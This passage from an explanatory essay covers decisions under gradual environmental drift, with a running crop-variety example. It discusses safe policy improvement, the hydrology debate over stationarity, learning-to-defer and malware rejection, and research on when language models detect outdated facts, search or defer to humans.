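To calculate the confidence limits, SPIN takes the gaps between the past estimates and the fitted curve, flips the sign of each gap at random, adds the gaps back to the curve and fits it again. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast could vary by chance. This technique, called the wild bootstrap, allows the noise to be larger in some episodes than in others.

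#### Results and failures

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommendation system, where users' interests changed in a seasonal cycle, and on a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, whose response to insulin changed over time. The permitted failure rate was 5%. For the recommendation test, the table gives the percentage of cases in which each method chose a policy worse than the trusted one. The second method assumes the environment does not change but requires a safety test, and the third forecasts the trend without a safety test.

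| Speed of change | SPIN | Stationary, with test | Trend, no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The method that assumed stationarity failed most often when change was slow. Fast change made its performance estimates so variable that few policies passed the safety test, so it usually kept the trusted one. Under slow change, the estimates looked precise even as they went out of date, as with the thirty-year mean of variety A. Forecasting the trend was not enough by itself, since the method that did so without a safety test failed even more often.

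SPIN's failure rate slightly exceeded the permitted 5% at the two higher speeds of change. Its confidence limits are exact only with unlimited data, and it saves data by reusing old test episodes in later tests, which makes the tests less independent. SPIN's caution also reduced its gains in a stationary environment, where it improved on the trusted policy by an average of 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the method that assumed stationarity. Under slow change, SPIN improved more than that method, by 0.28 compared with 0.12. In the diabetes test, the two methods improved treatment by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept failures near the permitted rate.

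These results are indirect evidence about warming, because users' interests in the recommendation test were cyclical. SPIN can use other curves, including a straight line, but the chosen curve must have the right shape. Chandak and colleagues warn that the method isn't safe if performance changes abruptly, as when a robot is damaged, or if the system's own actions cause the drift. SPIN also requires every action to have had some chance of being chosen in the past, so an adviser that has only recommended A has no data for evaluating B.

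#### Which option has to prove itself

The test treats the two options differently, which matters a great deal on a farm. Suppose the farm grows some of each variety every year, and the adviser fits a straight line to each record. It uses all the harvests and assumes bell-curve noise of known size, which makes the test easier to pass than SPIN's. If A is the established variety, B's lower limit typically doesn't rise above A's upper limit until year 34, and the farm loses about 4.6 t/ha by waiting. If B is the established variety, A typically never passes, and the farm loses 10.5 t/ha by planting B every year from year 0 to year 20, including 1.0 t/ha in year 0.

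Part of this delay comes from using two separate limits. A single test of the difference between the varieties, with the same 5% failure rate, would typically switch from A to B in year 29 and lose 1.8 t/ha.

Either test guarantees only that a change is unlikely to make things worse. Neither protects against keeping the established option too long. If a farm treats A as safe because it has always grown A, the test would favor the variety that is declining. The fallback should be the option with the more stable yield, which here is B, even though the farm then gives up A's better years. Worst-case planning avoids this problem because the case for A weakens every year that nobody measures it.

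### The dispute among water planners

Hydrologists have argued for years about whether to plan for a trend at all. A reservoir or flood wall lasts for decades, so its designers can't correct an error after a few seasons, as an adviser can. In 2008, Milly and colleagues argued that planners should no longer assume stationarity by default, because climate change was altering rainfall, evaporation and river flow throughout the world.

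Their critics, Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), did not deny that the environment was changing. They argued in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards* that estimating a trend adds variance, which is worthwhile only if the trend removes enough bias. A trend taken from unreliable climate projections can increase the bias too, in which case a stationary model with safety factors may give a better design. They thought an engineer needed an independent reason to believe in a trend, such as records of how a city has spread over a river basin.

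The yields of variety A show when this argument holds. A forecaster with thirty years of harvests could predict the yield thirty years after the last one by extending a fitted line or by using the mean. Ignoring noise, if the decline continues at the same rate, the line is right and the mean is 2.2 t/ha too high. If the decline stops when the record ends, the line is 1.5 t/ha too low and the mean is only 0.7 t/ha too high. The line is closer as long as the future decline is more than about a quarter as fast as the past one. That seems a reasonable bet for a crop that suffers from heat in a warming climate, but a much less clear one for floods on a particular river.

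Old records give some reason to doubt that rivers are undergoing lasting change. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* argues that longer records contain local trends everywhere, but that these trends don't keep going in one direction. *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* (Matalas, 2012) also questions the claim that stationarity is dead. Critics also argue that some stationary processes have long memories, so high or low values can persist for decades and look like a lasting change.

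Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, re-examined published trend models for three US rivers, including the Red River of the North, and added confidence intervals to the models' estimates. They concluded that when analysts choose a trend only because it fits the record, uncertainty about its shape can cancel any gain in accuracy. Such a model also implies that the trend will continue for the whole life of the structure being designed. They recommend using a trend only where analysts can identify a clear physical cause, and otherwise using a stationary model with a full account of its uncertainty.

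#### The reply

Milly and colleagues answered in 2015 that they had never proposed fitting trends to river records alone or relying on a single climate projection. They agreed that natural variability may still hide the effect of warming in many records. But a designer who waits for statistical significance risks missing a real trend, a more serious error when the structure has to last for decades. The physics of a warmer atmosphere is a reason to expect change even where the record doesn't yet show it.

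They also said that uncertain projections can be useful without probabilities. A planner can use the most extreme projected scenarios to look for failures that the system must avoid, however unlikely they are. This is close to maximin, except that it uses the range of projections instead of a limit on the drift.

Part of the disagreement is over what "stationary" means. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, recommend stationary models of the future that cover the variability from every source of change, including changes nobody can predict. Where past changes have a known cause, such as urban growth, they would first adjust the old observations to represent future conditions. Milly and colleagues reply that if the uncertainty is larger for the future than for the past, the probabilities have changed over time, so the model isn't stationary.

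A calculation by Montanari and Koutsoyiannis shows why the choice still has practical consequences. They point out that if the mean is itself a random draw each year, the result is a stationary process with a wider spread. For example, yearly noise of 0.5 t/ha and a mean that varies by 0.3 t/ha give a spread of 0.58 t/ha, because the squares add. But good and bad years tend to cancel out in this model, and they don't under steady drift. A fixed margin of 0.5 t/ha below A's yield in year 10 covers ten years of its actual decline, or five years of the fastest decline the adviser considers possible. Beyond those periods the margin is too small, regardless of what the planner calls the model.

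A stationary estimate with a margin is therefore sound if the designer chooses the margin for the structure's whole lifetime. Both sides also warned against too large a margin. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis warned that it can make a project unaffordable. Milly and colleagues warned that abandoning proven methods for untested ones could lead to gross overdesign or catastrophic failure, and acknowledged that nobody had yet found a suitable successor to stationarity.

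#### A new rainfall standard

The United States has since begun to change its official rainfall estimates, which engineers use to size drains and culverts. The current standard, Atlas 14, assumes that the probability of extreme rain stays the same. According to NOAA, the replacement, Atlas 15, drops that assumption. NOAA planned to publish estimates for the 48 contiguous states in 2026 and for the rest of the country in 2027. One volume would describe present conditions, allowing for trends in past observations. Another would use climate models to project the estimates to 2100.

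Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ordered a review of the volume of projections, and work on it stopped for months, the Daily Herald reported. According to slides from NOAA (2025), the full release would contain a single volume with only present-day estimates, although the agency's website continued to describe two volumes.

Estimates for the present day remove the lag in the old standard, but an engineer can't use them alone to decide how much margin to add to a culvert that has to last fifty years. Without the projections, each designer has to assume an upper limit on how much extreme rainfall will change over that time, or leave the culvert with a margin that may become too small.

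## Handing the decision to a person

A safety margin covers only the drift that its designer allowed for. An adviser can also pass the decision to someone who may know more. This helps only if the adviser defers at the right times, and drift makes those times hard to recognise because it distorts both the adviser's forecasts and its estimate of its own errors.

### When asking is worth the cost

Asking takes time and money, so the adviser should do it only when deciding alone would cost more on average. Let p be the chance that its choice is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. If the person always chooses correctly, the adviser should defer when

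$$pL > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose a wrong choice loses 0.5 t/ha and asking a person is equivalent to losing 0.1 t/ha. The adviser should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 20%. If the person can also be wrong, the adviser's chance of error has to exceed the person's by more than 20 percentage points, so the threshold rises to 30% for an agronomist who is wrong one time in ten.

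The adviser has to estimate p, and an outdated model will estimate it badly. Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance of error, which was correct when it was trained, but drift has since raised the true figure to 30%. Because its estimate is too low, the model never hands the decision to a person. The farm loses an average of 0.15 t/ha a year to the model's mistakes, but would lose only 0.1 if a person were asked every year.

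The gap between stated and true error can be much wider. In year 30, the expected yield is 6.5 t/ha for variety A and 7.0 for B, so planting A loses 0.5 t/ha. But the mean of A's thirty harvests is about 7.28, with an apparent standard error of 0.12. An adviser that is given B's yield and treats A's harvests as draws from an unchanging distribution would put the chance that A is worse at about 1%, and would recommend A without consulting a person.

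An adviser with a six-year window needs less help. In its worst year, year 24, it picks the wrong variety about 45% of the time. But the varieties then differ by only 0.2 t/ha, so the expected loss is 0.09 t/ha, slightly less than the cost of asking. The adviser that would gain most from asking is therefore the one that, by its own figures, shouldn't ask. A signal based on recent misses, such as a conformal interval that has become unbounded, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

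### Training the model and the rule together

A fixed threshold ignores what the person is good at. An agronomist may be excellent at judging disease risk and no better than the model at judging drought. "Learning to defer" trains the predictor and the deferral rule together, using past cases that include the person's answers as well as the true outcomes. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard version, in which the loss for each case is

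$$(1-r)\,\mathbb{I}[h \neq y] + r\,\mathbb{I}[m \neq y]$$

Here h is the model's answer, m is the person's answer and y is the truth. The value of r is 1 when the rule defers to the person and 0 otherwise. Each bracket equals 1 for a mistake, and the loss counts only the mistakes of whoever made the decision. The best rule under this loss is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. In practice, developers add "defer" to the model's possible answers, and training raises the score of that answer on cases that the person got right.

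The deferral rule uses the training records to estimate how likely the model and the person each are to be right, so it goes out of date along with the model. Suppose that on a certain type of field the model was right 90% of the time and the agronomist 80%, so the rule learned not to defer. If drift lowers the model's accuracy to 70%, deferring becomes the better choice, but the rule still compares 90% with 80%. Retraining the model on new harvests corrects only the model's side of the comparison. Updating the other side requires new answers from the agronomist, who sees only the cases that the system passes on.

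### Rejecting unfamiliar programs

Developers of malware detectors have tested deferral on several years of real drift. Malicious apps change as their authors try to evade detection, and harmless apps change as developers add features. A detector can "reject" an app it can't classify reliably, which means quarantining it until an analyst examines it.

In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) describe a rejection system called Transcendent. It gives each new app a credibility score, which is the share of earlier apps in the predicted class that were at least as unusual for that class as the new one. The system rejects the prediction if the score is below a threshold. They set the thresholds to give the best results on older data while rejecting less than 15% of apps.

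They used about 259,000 Android apps, training the detector on apps from 2014 and testing it month by month to the end of 2018 without retraining. The table gives the average F1 score over those 48 months. F1 combines the share of malicious apps that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The ranges cover three versions of the system.

| Basis for rejecting | F1 on accepted apps | F1 on rejected apps |
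|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 0.41–0.48 | |
| Detector's own probability | 0.39–0.53 | 0.41–0.43 |
| Credibility | 0.76–0.95 | 0.00–0.06 |

Without rejection, the detector became worse than random within a year. With credibility scores, two versions kept F1 above 0.8 for two years. An F1 of zero on the rejected apps means the detector would have missed every malicious one among them. It doesn't show that every rejection was necessary, because F1 doesn't count harmless apps the detector would have cleared correctly.

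The detector's own probabilities were almost useless for this purpose. They show which of the two classes an app resembles more, even if it resembles neither closely. Credibility measures how well the app fits the class the detector assigned.

The drawback was a growing workload for analysts. Rejections started near 15% of apps and rose every year, to an average of 26 apps a day, nearly a fifth of the total. That was manageable on a research dataset. But McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *DRMD*, cite estimates of up to 10,000 new apps a day on Google's store and a review capacity of 80 a day at an average company. Rejecting 15% of those 10,000 apps would give analysts 1,500 to review each day.

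Later tests are less encouraging. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) compared ten detectors and four versions of Transcendent over 30 months ending in December 2024. The ten detectors received new labels every month, and each system could reject 50 to 400 apps a month. Rejection lowered F1 on the accepted apps for most of the detectors, so they had classified many of the rejected apps correctly. Rejection raised F1 for all four versions of Transcendent. But F1 declined over time for every method, and the method with the highest F1 never had the most reliable confidence scores.

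One detector in that study, CADE, looks for apps far from every known group. Most of its errors were on apps close to a known group, where its confidence was high. New malware that imitates harmless apps would produce this pattern.

McFadden and colleagues used reinforcement learning to build rejection into the detector itself, which labels each app "harmless" or "malicious" or rejects it. Rejecting an app that it would have classified correctly brings a penalty of ten times the reward for the correct answer, plus a fixed amount. Rejecting one that it would have misclassified brings a reward of a tenth of the penalty it avoided. Rewards are larger for more recent apps, which pushes the system toward current conditions. With rejection, the system beat the best conventional detector by an average of 14.5 percentage points of F1, but the standard deviation across settings was 12.9, so the advantage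 depended heavily on the dataset and on how the researchers described the apps.

Rejecting unfamiliar inputs misses the same changes as monitoring inputs for drift. An adviser whose only inputs are soil and variety will never refer a decision to a person in response to a fall in variety A's yield, however large.

### Language models and outdated facts

Large language models have the same weakness with facts. Their training data end at a cutoff date, while office-holders, prices and medical guidelines keep changing. A model can search the web or decline to answer. A search costs much less than an hour of an expert's time, so by the cost rule even a small chance of error justifies searching. But the model still needs some sign that its information may be out of date.

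A model's confidence gives almost no indication that a fact it learned is outdated. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested six open models with cutoffs from 2022 to 2024 on 3,511 questions about positions that change hands, such as head of government or football coach. They scored methods for detecting outdated facts by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random outdated fact above a random current one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Methods that measure the model's uncertainty, or look for internal signs that an answer is false, scored 0.49 to 0.57. A simple classifier they trained to detect outdated facts from the model's internal activity scored 0.83 to 0.95.

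They also asked pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed after one model's cutoff but before the other's. The classifier gave the older model the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. A model can't learn about an event that hasn't happened yet, so the classifier presumably responds to something related, perhaps how little the model learned about the fact in the months before its cutoff. The method requires access to a model's internal activity.

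Some developers rely on written instructions instead. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a set that requires a search whenever the model is "remotely uncertain" that its knowledge is current. If a model is as confident about outdated facts as about current ones, it will often fail to search when that instruction is meant to apply. Other instructions in the set are safer because they always require a search on certain subjects, such as politics, sport and weather.

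In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested when commercial models search. They wrote 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025, after the models' cutoffs, and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched for 20% of the news questions. For another 47%, it chose "not enough information" without using its search tool.

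When a news question contained a hint such as a year or the word "recent", GPT-5 mini and Grok searched 98 to 99% of the time, compared with 77 to 82% without one. Questions about slowly changing conditions seldom contain such a hint. For example, a farmer asking which of two varieties yields more has no reason to mention the date. The test was small, and faults in the setup made the search results for two of the five products unusable.

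According to *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), agents that work over long periods also don't account for the time that passes between messages, so they may reuse an expired result or repeat a check whose result is still valid. Giving them explicit times did not bring their choices into line with people's preferences.

Models can also decline to answer, but they may then decline some questions they would have answered correctly. The table shows how five models in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) answered questions about changing medical knowledge. It leaves out invalid answers and answers that were never correct.

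| Model | Current answer | Outdated answer | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.1% | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 5.6% |

GPT-5 gave an outdated answer six times as often as it answered "unknown". GPT-4o was much more cautious and gave half as many outdated answers, but also far fewer current ones. Of its answers that were current or outdated, 14% were outdated, compared with 18% for GPT-5. This suggests that GPT-4o declined to answer almost as readily when it could have given the current answer as when it would have given an outdated one.

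Searching doesn't fully solve the problem, because old pages stay online beside new ones. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models on questions whose answers change quickly. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 49% to 70% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26% to 49%. Newer models have since replaced both. To find the cause of the remaining errors, the team gave the two most accurate models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only the pages that contained the answer, then added back the other pages from the search. In the most common failure, a model answered correctly from those pages alone but incorrectly when conflicting pages were present.

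Choosing the newest page does not reliably solve the problem. A newer page may answer a slightly different question, such as by giving a national record instead of the world record, or may repeat an old claim under a new date. Some of the test's reference answers were also out of date. In 76% of the errors the team found in them, the correct answer had changed since the reference answer was written.

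### Whether requests can become rare

A system that keeps asking a person for help saves little work, so theorists have studied when it can safely learn to decide alone. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider irreparable mistakes, such as a serious surgical error. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The aim is for the agent's total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's, while it asks for help in an ever smaller share of rounds.

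They first prove that, in general, an agent cannot reliably avoid catastrophe if its requests for help become rare. They divide the range of situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the next. If requests become rare, the agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess and is often wrong. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over enough rounds catastrophe becomes almost certain.

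It becomes possible if the mentor's behavior follows a fixed pattern that is simple enough to learn, and if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent then follows its best guess at the mentor's pattern and asks at random now and then. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action that the agent is about to take. If n numbers describe a situation, the count of requests over T rounds grows roughly as

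$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

Without its constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 2,150 requests over 10,000 rounds if one number describes the situation, and about 8,000 if ten do. Requests eventually become rare, but the formula allows a great many before then.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward, in worlds where an action can permanently rule out better options. Again, the average shortfall from the mentor's reward and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both approach zero.

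These guarantees weaken under steady drift. In the full formula, the number of requests also grows with the spread of the situations that the agent meets, and a warming climate keeps widening that spread. For example, an adviser might ask for help whenever a summer is hotter than every earlier one. In a stable climate with independent years, the nth summer has a 1/n chance of setting a record, so the chance of a request falls to one in thirty by year 30 and keeps falling. But if summers warm by a tenth of a standard deviation a year, as fast relative to the noise as A's yield falls, the chance settles at about one in six.

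Concept drift causes the opposite fault, making the adviser ask the mentor too rarely. The theory assumes that the mentor would always give the same answer in the same situation. If the adviser's description of a field leaves out temperature, year 30 can look the same as year 5, and an agronomist's advice from year 5 to plant A still appears to fit.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, show that requests can fade even in a changing world. Their agent starts with a list of possible models of the world, gives each a probability and updates the probabilities as it learns. At each step:

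1. It takes the most probable models until they account for a set share of its belief, such as 95%.
2. It finds the plan with the best worst-case result among those models.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well the mentor would do.
4. If the mentor's estimated result beats the plan's by more than a random margin, it defers. Otherwise it follows the plan.

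In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of deferring approaches zero. With enough pessimism, it is also very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before, unless the mentor causes it first.

The models on the agent's list can include laws of change, so the world doesn't have to stop changing. An agent that considers "A's yield falls by a constant amount each year" can learn the rate and then expect the decline. But the true law has to be on the list from the start. If every model assumes stationarity, the proof doesn't apply to a world with drift. The theory also doesn't account for the amount of computation required, which can be prohibitive, or show how much an agent can learn from thirty harvests.

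### When the person changes too

All these rules assume that the person's reliability stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Their method, EDA-L2D, lets the deferral rule depend on the time and on whether the person's recent answers were correct.

They tested it with simulated experts whose accuracy followed patterns from real people. In one test, the expert classified pictures with the accuracy of real volunteers, some of whom got worse during a session. For the volunteer whose accuracy declined sharply late in the session, the combined accuracy of person and model was about 93.8%, up from 90.4% with ordinary learning to defer. For the volunteer with the smallest gain, it rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. In a chest X-ray test, average AUROC rose from 0.79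 to 0.84, although the researchers had exaggerated the expert's fatigue to make the differences between methods clearer.

Most of the gain came from learning when people usually tire. Withholding all information about the expert's recent answers lowered accuracy in the picture test by at most 0.36 percentage points. Fatigue recurs every day, so a system can predict it well from old records, but it can't use them in the same way to tell that an agronomist's experience is going out of date.

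Mou and colleagues also hold the task fixed, so only the person's chance of being right changes with time. In a warming climate, the model's chance changes too. A rule could track both, but it would need regular outcomes from both the model's decisions and the person's. A system that rarely defers can't detect whether the person has improved, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to find out. For the same reason, the bandit rules keep retrying a variety that looks worse. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns during use which expert to consult. In a simulation where two experts gradually swapped specialities, the algorithm changed the share of cases it sent to each as the swap progressed.

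Farmers' experience may be outdated in the same direction as the model's data, depending on how much weight they give to older seasons. Suppose that in year 30 the adviser with the thirty-year mean asks a farmer to decide. A farmer who judges by the last twenty harvests would put A's yield at about 7.03 t/ha, still just above B's 7.0, and would confirm the mistake. One who judges by the last ten would put it at 6.78 and choose B. This example is hypothetical, but it shows that agreement between a person and a model is weak evidence when both rely on the same past. A person adds more when they have information the model lacks, as Malawi's technical group had from the fields.
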